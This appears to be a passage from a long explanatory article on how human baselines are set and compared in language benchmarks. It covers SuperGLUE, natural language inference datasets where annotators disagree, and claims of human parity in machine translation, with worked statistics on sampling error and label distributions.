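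Systems lead on six of the ten rows, and people lead on COPA, WiC, WSC and the broad diagnostic. The systems' lead on the gender diagnostic is probably meaningless. That test pairs sentences that differ only in a pronoun's gender, and the score is the percentage of pairs for which a system gives the same answer to both sentences, so a system that gives one answer to everything scores 100. Vega v2, the system that scored 100.0, scored −0.4 on the broad diagnostic, where zero is chance level. Wang and colleagues got the same two scores from a crude baseline that was right on half of the gender items, no better than guessing. The other four systems scored between 92.7 and 96.1 on the gender diagnostic, all below people, so a fairer count is five rows for systems and five for people.

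### What 100 items can show

Because people answered only a sample of most tests, their scores carry a sampling error. With n items and a share p of correct answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For BoolQ that gives

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.061.

The human score of 89.0% comes from a hundred questions, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. The best system's score of 92.4% is well inside that range, and its sampling error is under one point because the system answered all 3,245 questions. If the crowdworkers had answered four more questions correctly, they would have outscored the system.

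The same reasoning weakens some of the human leads. On WiC the interval is about 4.5 points either way, which is larger than the 2.3-point gap between people and the best system. On COPA people got all 100 items right, so the formula gives an error of zero, which cannot be correct. A panel with a true accuracy of 97% would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right, so people's true accuracy could be a little below the best system's 99.4%. On WSC people answered every item correctly, but the best system missed only two.

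Sampling error on BoolQ, RTE and WiC alone is also enough to move the human average by about a point in either direction, twice DeBERTa's lead over humans in January 2021. By late 2022 the leading system, Vega v2, averaged 91.3, and its lead was larger than this error.

The choice of items cannot explain the lead on ReCoRD either, since people answered all 10,000. MultiRC is less clear, because Declerck and colleagues list the human result as covering the full test, while Wang and colleagues mark it as coming from an earlier release that contained only part of their test set. Even so, 7.8 points is a lot to attribute to the choice of items. For these two tasks, it matters more whether the people tried hard enough and whether the gold labels were right.

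### Answers that careful readers get wrong

Declerck and colleagues examined the tasks on which human scores were suspiciously low and found many doubtful gold labels. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is labelled "true". Another passage explains how many substitutes a football team may use, and according to the gold label, the same player can be substituted twice. In MultiRC, a news story reports the death of an art collector at 81. The candidate answers "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are both labelled true, but "81" is labelled false.

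A careful reader of that story will lose marks on it. In MultiRC the effect on scores is larger than it looks, because the second of its two scores gives credit for a question only if every candidate answer is marked correctly. Humans scored 51.9% on that measure. A system trained on thousands of labels from the same source may do better on such items by learning the quirks of those labels, as happened with ImageNet.

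We can't tell from these examples how many points people lost, because Declerck and colleagues picked them by hand and did not estimate an error rate. A few of their objections are also debatable. For example, one question asks whether you are allowed to have your phone in prison, and they object to the answer "no" because the passage says only that most prisons forbid it, but many careful readers would still answer no.

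In a small study at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants judged six pairs of phrases from the WiC dataset. One pair was "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", which the gold label marks as the same sense of "fall". Of the 24 people who answered, 17 disagreed. Another pair used "picture" in describing a depressing picture of life in Poland and a man with no clear picture of himself. The gold label marks the senses as different, but 18 of the 25 participants thought they were the same.

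The majority matched the gold label on three of the six pairs. Of the 149 individual votes, 78 (52%) were right, about what random guessing would give. Half of the pairs also appear in the authors' own list of problem cases, so the six were presumably not a random sample, and the result does not show that the published human score of 80% is wrong. The votes do show that WiC contains human label variation. Dictionaries divide words into senses differently, and WiC's gold labels follow the divisions in its source dictionaries, which the human annotators were not allowed to see. Systems could learn something about those divisions from 6,000 training examples.

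### Two kinds of human on SQuAD

SQuAD's human baseline has also varied. The original paper's abstract reports a human F1 of 86.8, while later work, such as *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), uses 91.2.

On the first version of SQuAD, the human baseline came from scoring one worker's answers against those of the others. For the second version, which added unanswerable questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority vote. They also paid workers about 17 cents a question, up from six, based on one minute per question at $10.50 an hour. By 2023 the best systems led people in exact match by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. Replacing a single worker with a panel would be expected to shrink the lead, although the new questions may also have contributed.

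### From a high average to language ability

After reviewing both benchmarks, Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman ability in the language models of the time. They also said they had not shown people to be better, because nobody had compared the two under fair conditions. That seems right for SuperGLUE as a whole. Most of the flaws they found put people at a disadvantage, but correcting them could reduce a machine lead without reversing it, and several human leads were too small to mean much.

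Even a fair comparison would not have shown whether a high SuperGLUE score amounts to general language understanding. Every task has a short answer that a computer can mark, usually a choice between two or three options. Wang and colleagues left out tasks that needed specialist knowledge. They also left out many tasks that involve writing, because automatic scores for written text often disagree with human judgment. The test is entirely in English and does not require a system to hold a conversation or explain an answer.

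Results on other tests from the same years suggest that these omissions mattered. When Declerck and colleagues wrote, people led the best system by 8 points on XTREME, a benchmark covering dozens of languages, and by 87% to 54.2% on a set of mathematical questions. The XTREME figure needs some caution, because Shavrina and Malykh found that its makers had extrapolated human scores to languages in which they had tested nobody. The gap in mathematics was too wide to be a matter of method. (Systems have long since closed it.)

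DeBERTa scored 90.3 after researchers had trained it further on labelled examples of the tasks, including over 9,000 for BoolQ and about 100,000 for ReCoRD. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that without this training, given only a written prompt and one worked example per task, DeBERTa averaged 68.4, more than 20 points lower. The crowdworkers had seen at most a few dozen examples. The high score was therefore good evidence that a model could learn each of these tasks from enough labelled data, but weak evidence of the flexibility that people usually mean by understanding a language. Microsoft made much the same point in its own announcement.

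### Scores since 2022

General-purpose models now do most of these tasks from a prompt alone. Declerck and colleagues cite early tests in which ChatGPT got 58.0% on COPA and 64.6% on WiC, and set the model aside as far below human level. By September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 98.4% on COPA with no training on the task, according to *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Its average over seven of the eight tasks was 86.4, while the human average for the same seven works out to 89.5.

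Gemini 2.5 Flash is far more capable than DeBERTa by any broader measure, yet DeBERTa scored higher on those seven tasks, with an average of 89.7. In the same experiments, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, also beat Gemini, scoring 87.5 after training on the tasks. Gemini's weakest result among the tasks with a single score was 71.6% on WiC, where the Copenhagen participants could not agree on the answers either. At this level, the ranking depends heavily on whether a model has trained on the benchmark's own labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind the leading models of 2026, so its score doesn't measure how well they read.

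Laboratories have stopped reporting SuperGLUE scores for much the same reason. Samuel Bowman, one of its creators, told VentureBeat in January 2021 that he saw no reason to expect it to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin. Active competition on its leaderboard ended in 2022, according to the tracking site CodeSOTA. The best score by then was 91.3, and some of the remaining errors involved disputed gold labels. Developers moved on to harder tests, many written by experts.

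## Judging whether one sentence follows from another

In natural language inference, a system takes one sentence, the premise, as true and labels a second sentence, the hypothesis, as entailed (it follows from the premise), contradicted (it must be false) or neutral (it could be true or false). Two of SuperGLUE's tasks, RTE and CB, are of this type.

One premise, taken from a photo caption, is that "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" at sunrise, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". A parachute brings people down safely, which supports the hypothesis, but someone gliding for fun was never in danger and may not be falling. Three of the first five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the gold label was entailment. When researchers later asked 100 people, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

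The item comes from SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions. As *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes, crowdworkers read a caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A later dataset, MNLI, applied the same method to letters, fiction, telephone conversations and other texts.

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every situation in which the premise is true. Language researchers mostly use a looser definition, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, trace this definition to the early years of the task. Under this definition, people's answers determine the right answer.

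Scores on these datasets can mislead for two unrelated reasons. Careful readers disagree about some items, including the parachute one, so the gold label is only the answer that got the most votes. Nobody disputes the labels of other items, but a system can find them without working out how the two sentences are related.

### How often readers disagree

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 500 pairs of sentences from five datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers, who moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 answers each. If the disagreement were only noise, the answers to a pair should scatter around a single value. To test this, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several, and checked which better predicted ten answers they had held back. Most pairs had one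 cluster of answers, but 20% had a substantial second cluster, including a pair that depended on whether swatting something is always forceful.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether readers disagreed because they lacked context and filled it in differently. They showed people the same inferences as single words, as sentences and within a paragraph. The variance of the answers rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, people agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic, but they divided after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Longer texts are also more tiring, which may explain some of the increase. But tired readers should give scattered answers rather than split into two camps, and the tendency to split also rose between words and sentences before levelling off.

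Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed with the gold label. In the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, the new majority label differed from the gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These were the most doubtful items, so the changes affect only about 4% of the SNLI development set and 5% of the MNLI development set.

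Some of the new verdicts were clear. One caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Under the gold label, it follows that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Such reversals are to be expected when few annotators vote. If readers divide 60–40 between two labels, 40% of three-to-two votes will favour the less popular label.

Nie and colleagues also tested the leading models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa, and sorted the items by how much people agreed on the answer. Accuracy was about 90% on the items with the most agreement and about 50% on those with the least, where some models did no better than chance. Most of the errors the models shared were on items that people disagreed about. By 2020, much of the remaining room for improvement on these benchmarks was in predicting the majority answer when people disagreed.

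### Scoring a model against every answer

Instead of checking a model against the majority label, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. ChaosNLI does this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's and m is the midpoint between them, so that mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 for each label i, the distance is

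D = √( ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ) ).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and about 0.83 when they have no label in common.

Suppose 60% of people choose entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction, while a model assigns entailment a probability of 1. The midpoints are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The first sum is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.105, and the second is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.223. Half of their total is 0.164, and the square root of that is 0.40. The table compares this model with three others.

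| Model's answer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Matches the majority? | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of entailment | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes | 0.40 |
| Leans towards entailment | 50% | 40% | 10% | Yes | 0.08 |
| Leans towards neutral | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 0.15 |
| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | Tie | 0.23 |

The model that leans towards neutral gets the majority label wrong, but its probabilities match people's opinions much better than those of the model that is certain of its answer. Even a model that gives each of the three labels a probability of one third comes closer to those opinions than the certain one.

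This happened with real models too. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, equal thirds for the three labels were an average distance of 0.30 from the human answers, and none of the nine models that Nie and colleagues tested came closer. On the SNLI part, the best model's distance was 0.22, compared with 0.38 for equal thirds. Nie and colleagues also had a separate group of 100 people label 200 items from each part. This group's distributions differed from the original group's by only 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI, so the way people divide among the labels is highly repeatable.

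Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had suggested a different measure, cross-entropy (−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ), which becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label that even one person chose. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) dropped cross-entropy from its contest on predicting disagreement, citing evidence that it behaves counterintuitively. For inference items, the contest used a measure based on the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each label.

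### Telling variation from carelessness

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers should stop treating disagreement over labels as noise. People may disagree because the matter is subjective or because several answers are plausible, whereas the usual practice assumes that every item has one true label. In those cases, discarding the minority's answers removes information from the training and test data.

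Some of the disagreement between crowdworkers comes from carelessness. Nearly 40% of the workers who applied to label SNLI and MNLI items for ChaosNLI failed an entry test of five easy questions, and Nie and colleagues later blocked 14% for poor work. Those who stayed were still wrong about 8% of the time on items that nearly everyone answers in the same way. The seven people who thought that the woman with headphones was definitely listening to music may have made a careless mistake, but such mistakes cannot explain the even split over the parachute.

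Annotators' reasons provide a more direct test. VariErr NLI applies this test to 500 MNLI items, counting a label as an error if the annotator who chose it later rejects the explanation for it. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for these items. On one item, the premise is "yeah i can believe that" and the hypothesis is "I agree with what you said." Two annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. Both answers are easy to defend, because finding something believable usually, but not always, implies agreeing with it.

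Plank is right about items like these, but raw vote shares still include some mistakes, so a model that matched them perfectly would have to predict people's mistakes as well as their opinions.

### Recent models and the majority label

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI to 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best model matched the majority of the 100 human labels on 85.3% of the SNLI items and 72.0% of the MNLI items. These scores are low for models this capable, but people had already disagreed about these items.

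Li and colleagues do not report how often a single person matches the majority, but their results imply limits on that rate. The chance that two randomly chosen annotators agree on an item is the sum of the squared shares of the three labels. Their published figures imply that this chance averages 54.6% on MNLI and 66.0% on SNLI. These are lower limits, because the share of the most popular label is never smaller than the sum of squares. If the most popular label has share m, the sum of squares is at least m² + (1 − m)²/2, which gives upper limits of 71% and 80% for the average share. An average annotator therefore matches the majority on between 54.6% and 71% of MNLI items and between 66.0% and 80% of SNLI items.

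| Who answers | Matches the majority, SNLI (%) | Matches the majority, MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, on average (calculated) | 66–80 | 55–71 |
| RoBERTa-large, 2020 | 78.7 | 63.5 |
| Average of 32 recent models | 81.2 | 66.0 |
| Best of 32 recent models | 85.3 | 72.0 |
| A second group of 100 people, voting | 94 | 86 |

On SNLI, even the average model scores above the average annotator. On MNLI, the best model is one point above the upper limit, which is within sampling error for 1,000 items. Li and colleagues gave the models only the names of the three labels, while the human annotators had definitions, an example and practice with feedback.

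The second group of people scored well above every model, though on only 200 items per dataset. So here too, the result depends on whether people answer individually or vote.

Voting helps the models much less. The 32 models together scored 86.5% on SNLI, barely above the best single model, and 68.6% on MNLI, below the best. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) attributes this to shared errors. All nine models in that study disagreed with the human majority label on the same 51 of 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. On about half of the 51, the models chose "contradiction" and most people did not. This consistent difference may come from a stricter reading of the sentences, which counts as a mistake when answers are scored against the majority label.

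### Predicting how people will divide

Li and colleagues also used the votes of the 32 models to predict how the 100 people would divide. The prediction was about as accurate as the votes of 3.75 randomly chosen people on SNLI and 2.3 on MNLI, so asking five people would predict the division better than asking these 32 models. They estimated that adding more models of the same sort would raise these figures to at most 4.0 and 2.4.

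But each model gave only one label per item, so the spread all came from differences between models. A single model can also estimate how people's labels split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* In 98% of comparisons on the items that divided people most, asking a model for a percentage worked better than sampling its answer ten times.

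Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason on problems that have one checkable answer. The reasoning models did better on the divisive items in only 18% of comparisons, but asking the chat models to think step by step helped in 70%. The researchers suggest that training on problems with a single answer prepares a model poorly for questions with several valid ones.

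*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI. Writing out their reasoning usually brought the models' probabilities closer to the distribution of human answers, even when it lowered their accuracy. The researchers then gave each model reasoning that other models had written. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the model given the text accounted for 83% of the variation in distance from the human answers. The text determines which label comes first but has little effect on how a model divides the remaining probability. These results do not contradict those of Ni and colleagues, who compared models with different training, because Chen and colleagues compared the same models before and after reasoning.

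*Lost in Inference* (2024) found that newer and larger models came closer to the human answers on ChaosNLI. But a much weaker model can still do better than a stronger one if it has trained on the relevant annotators' labels. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), a version of RoBERTa trained on an emotion dataset had an average divergence of 0.30 from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without that training, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.59. Examples in the prompt can supply some of the same information. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed models how particular annotators had labelled other items and had them predict each person's next label. Pooling the predictions gave competitive forecasts of the overall split.

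### Right answers without the premise

In 2018 two teams trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. Without the premise, a classifier should not do much better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. Gururangan and colleagues reached about 67% accuracy on SNLI and 53% on MNLI (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). Poliak and colleagues did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*).

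The clues came from the way crowdworkers had written the hypotheses. The quickest way to write a false sentence is often to add a negative word. In one MNLI item, quoted in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), the premise is "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis is "You have never outwitted me." Words such as "never" and "nobody" appear so often in contradictions that a classifier can learn to choose the "contradiction" label whenever a hypothesis contains one of them. To write true sentences, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

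Most of these labels are correct, and careful readers accept them, so collecting 100 votes per item would not have revealed the problem. The shortcut also gives systems trained on the dataset an advantage over people, because knowing how often "nobody" appears in contradictions doesn't help someone who judges each pair by reading both sentences.

### The lawyer and the actor

Another shortcut uses both sentences. In MNLI, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise is usually entailed. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers may have reused the premise's words to save effort. But the shortcut fails on simple cases. For example, "the lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "the actor saw the lawyer".

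McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS from sentences like these. It checks for three rules of thumb: that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, any unbroken run of its words, and any complete phrase within it. The rules give the right answer on half of the items, so a system that always follows them scores 50%. The models of 2019 came close to always following them. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) summarises their results as almost perfect where entailment was the correct answer and close to 0% on most of the other cases.

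A good MNLI score did not predict whether a model would avoid these errors. *BERTs of a feather* trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only random details of the training. The 100 copies had nearly the same MNLI accuracy, but on sentences that swap subject and object, like the one about the lawyer, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The errors came largely from the training data, since the same models learned to avoid many of them when McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training set.

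Later, larger models could do the task from a prompt, without training on MNLI's labels. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS with no examples in the prompt, which is about chance, and 73.2% with several.

Nobody appears to have published HANS scores for the leading models of 2026, presumably because the test is too easy to tell them apart. These models do not confuse who saw whom in a five-word sentence. The old failure persists in small models trained on the old data. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scores 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS items where shared words point to the wrong answer.

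These clues also recur in new datasets. On the original items of *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule based only on the number of shared words had an F1 score of 57%. After the items were filtered, the rule still scored 54% on the normal version and 40% on the hard one. A high score on the hard version is therefore much better evidence of inference than a high score on the normal version.

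### "Above human" without a right answer

On items like the one about the lawyer and the actor, "above human" has its ordinary meaning of making fewer mistakes than people do. People who are paying attention rarely get these items wrong, so there is little room to do better.

On SNLI items that divide readers, recent models match the majority answer more often than one person does. Matching the majority probably reflects careful reading when 93 people out of 100 agree. But when readers are closely divided, neither answer is a mistake, and a lead over the average annotator mainly shows that the system's answers are more typical.

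A system could also be better than people at predicting how readers will divide. Comparing its forecast with one person's label would be unfair, because a single label describes a divided group poorly. In the example above, even a forecast of one third for each label came closer to people's answers than a confident choice of the right majority label. A fair human baseline would come from people asked to estimate the split, and none of these studies includes one. Repeating the survey with 100 new people gives a distance of 0.06 or 0.07, which is roughly the best any forecaster could achieve.

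The looser definition of entailment depends on what readers infer, so no system can be more accurate than readers as a group. It can only predict their answers, perhaps more cheaply than a survey could. Under the logical definition, a system could be right where most people are wrong. Showing that would require gold labels from people trained to apply the logical definition, but the labels in SNLI and MNLI come from crowdworkers' votes.

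## Machine translation compared with professional translators

A sentence usually has many good translations, so a benchmark can't list all the right answers. Researchers therefore compare translation systems with people by asking raters to judge a machine's translation and a professional's, often without telling them which is which. The score that raters give the professional's translation is the human baseline. The result depends on who the raters are, how much of the text they see, and how good the professional's translation is.

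### Microsoft's claim of 2018

In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the machine's translations and for human translations of the same texts.

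The source text was 2,001 Chinese sentences from WMT, an annual conference that runs a public contest for translation systems. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one sentence at a time, in random order, with one English translation. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning.

| Translation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best new system | 69.0 |
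| Professional translation from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output that people had corrected | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| The contest's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

Microsoft's system scored almost seven points higher than the contest's human translation. Hassan and colleagues knew that this translation contained errors, so they ordered a new one and compared their system with that instead. They cautioned that parity did not mean that the system was better than people or free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

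### Finding no difference

Two translations can receive statistically indistinguishable ratings because they are equally good, or because there were too few ratings to detect a difference. Under Microsoft's definition, almost any decent system would reach parity in a test of ten sentences. To show that two translations are equally good, researchers need to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, and collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one.

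Microsoft's test was large for the field, with at least 1,827 ratings for each translation in the table. But those ratings all came from one sample of sentences, which the raters scored three times. On three other samples, the professional translation scored 0.4 to about 2 points higher than each of Microsoft's new systems, though never by a significant margin. If the professional and a given system were equally good, the professional would still score higher on all three samples one time in eight. These results are therefore only weak evidence of a difference in quality, and they aren't evidence that the two were equal.

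### Whole articles instead of single sentences

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience to compare the same two sets of translations. The translators saw the human and machine versions together and chose the better one, or neither. They judged both single sentences in random order and whole news articles. Four translators also saw the Chinese text and judged accuracy, while another four saw only the English and judged how well it read.

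| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of the English | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of the English | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Like Microsoft's crowdworkers, the professionals showed no significant preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences. They significantly preferred the human translation in the other three comparisons.

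The lack of a statistically significant difference in the first row is also only weak evidence that translators had no preference. Of the 189 votes that favoured one side, 86 (45.5%) went to the human translation. The 95% interval runs from about 38% to 53%, which is compatible with a slight preference for the human version or a strong one for the machine. If translators really chose the human version 55% of the time, a test with 189 votes would fail to detect that preference about seven times in ten.

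Some errors are visible only when sentences are read together. In an article about a festival in Hong Kong, the machine translated the festival's name as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A reader of the whole article would notice the change, but someone who sees only the second sentence in English has no reason to suspect an error. In another article, the machine used three names for the same WeChat app, including "Twitter Move Car".

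Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't keep names consistent. Current language models can translate a whole article at once, which removes the cause of this weakness. But raters who see only single sentences still can't tell whether a system has used the context well.

### Translations of translations

The contest's organisers had paid people to translate half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences from English news, so Microsoft's system was translating that half back into its original language. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, and the sentences originally written in Chinese had a 13% more varied vocabulary on a standard measure.

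In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank a professional's, Microsoft's and Google's translations of 49 articles. The rankers could see the neighbouring sentences. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

| Articles and raters | Professional translation | Microsoft's system |
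|---|---|---|
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 |
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Originally Chinese, professional raters | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| Originally Chinese, other raters | 1.32 | 0.94 |

The human lead is significant in the first and third rows, and neither side leads significantly in the other two. Microsoft's published ratings show the same effect, with the professional translation significantly better when Toral and colleagues analysed only the sentences that were originally Chinese. The professional raters also agreed with each other more than the researchers did (a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13). The evidence on expertise is weak because there were only two professionals, but it fits the results of larger studies since.

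Toral and colleagues also found errors in the professional translation, such as "Take a look of" and "Los Angles". They suspected that the translators were inexperienced or that someone had lightly corrected machine output. A system whose output is judged worse than this translation is presumably noticeably worse than a good translator.

The two groups of critics then worked together and ordered a second professional translation, which the agency edited heavily to make the English read well. For their paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), a bilingual reader checked 150 sentences in each version without knowing who or what had translated them.

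| Sentences with at least one such error, out of 150 | First professional | Second professional | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

The editing had removed content. When professional translators judged whole articles for accuracy, they did not significantly prefer the second professional's version to the machine's. So in 2018 the system was less accurate than one paid professional and about as accurate as another, although both professionals wrote better English than the system did.

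A similar reversal happened with Czech. In the 2018 WMT contest, a system that translated English into Czech scored significantly higher than the human translation. The next year, the organisers used only original source texts and showed raters the context, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system.

### Counting errors by weight

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error in the text and record its severity and its type, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. This shows what a rater objected to, which a rating between 0 and 100 does not. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives a major error a weight of 5, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25. The score is the sum of the weights, averaged over raters, so lower is better.

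The machine's second sentence about the festival also says it "is held" in a Hong Kong park on three days in July. The Chinese gives the days but no month. A rater might mark "Python" as a major mistranslation, "July" as a major addition and "is held" as slightly awkward, for a score of 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. If a second rater agrees and a third considers the invented month a minor error, the sentence scores (11 + 11 + 7) / 3 ≈ 9.7. The professional's version has one minor error, a missing "the" in "from 12th to the 14th", for a score of 1.

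Freitag and colleagues had professional translators, six for each of two language pairs, rate translations from the 2020 WMT contest using MQM. Separate groups of professionals and crowdworkers rated the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The table shows five of the ten translations from Chinese into English.

| Translation | Rank in the contest (of 9) | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM (lower is better) |
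|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| DiDi | 2 | 4.91 | 3.95 | 5.48 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |

The contest's crowdworkers had ranked Human B last, behind eight machines, but professionals ranked both human translations above every machine. Expertise was not the only difference, because the contest's crowdworkers had compared each translation with another English translation rather than with the Chinese. The two middle columns are a fairer comparison because both groups used the same scale. In those columns, the crowdworkers gave all ten translations nearly the same score, with THUNLP first and Human B seventh. The professionals gave lower scores, with a gap between the human and machine translations.

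Professionals also ranked all three human translations from English into German above every system. One of the three, a deliberately free paraphrase, had come last in the contest. Freitag and colleagues take this as a sign that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

Professional raters differ in severity. From Chinese into English, the strictest of the six gave an average error score of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50, a wider gap than the one between the human translations and the best machine. These differences largely cancel out in comparisons between translations, because each rater scored all ten versions of the same documents. The human translations also contained errors, worth about 3.5 points per passage. Human translators omitted and added more than the machines did. Most of the machines' error points came from mistranslations.

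### Results in 2024

By 2024 the WMT evaluation used original source texts, whole documents and professional raters. The raters marked errors as minor or major without classifying them by type, then gave an overall score from 0 to 100. The organisers grouped translations so that each group was significantly better than the ones below it.

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the professional human translation was in the top group for seven of eleven language pairs. For the other four, which were into Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese, at least one system ranked in a higher group than the human translation. The best systems translated English into Latin American Spanish almost flawlessly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, won in nine of the eleven pairs.

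The Hindi result is the least convincing. The organisers bought the human translations from several agencies and checked them with an automatic error counter based on GPT-4, which gave the Russian and Hindi versions the worst scores. The Russian agency improved its work, but the Hindi agency insisted that its translation was flawless. Months later, the raters put the Hindi translation in the third group. Kocmi and colleagues consider it substandard, so beating it is weak evidence that a system can outperform a professional. Ukrainian is a stronger example, because the automatic check found no such problem with the human translation.

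The more accurate translation can also be the less fluent one. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) scored accuracy and fluency separately for a human translation and several systems, including Claude 3.5. It found that the systems were more accurate but the human translation was clearly more fluent. On the combined score, the human translation and the two best systems were statistically level. The professionals of 2018 had also preferred human translations more strongly for the quality of their English than for their accuracy.

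### Results in 2026

The organisers of the 2026 contest encouraged their translators to correct machine output and commissioned no human translation for many language pairs, according to WMT (2026). *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the human ratings for sixteen pairs. Only six of these had human translations: English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese; Czech into German; and Chinese into Japanese.

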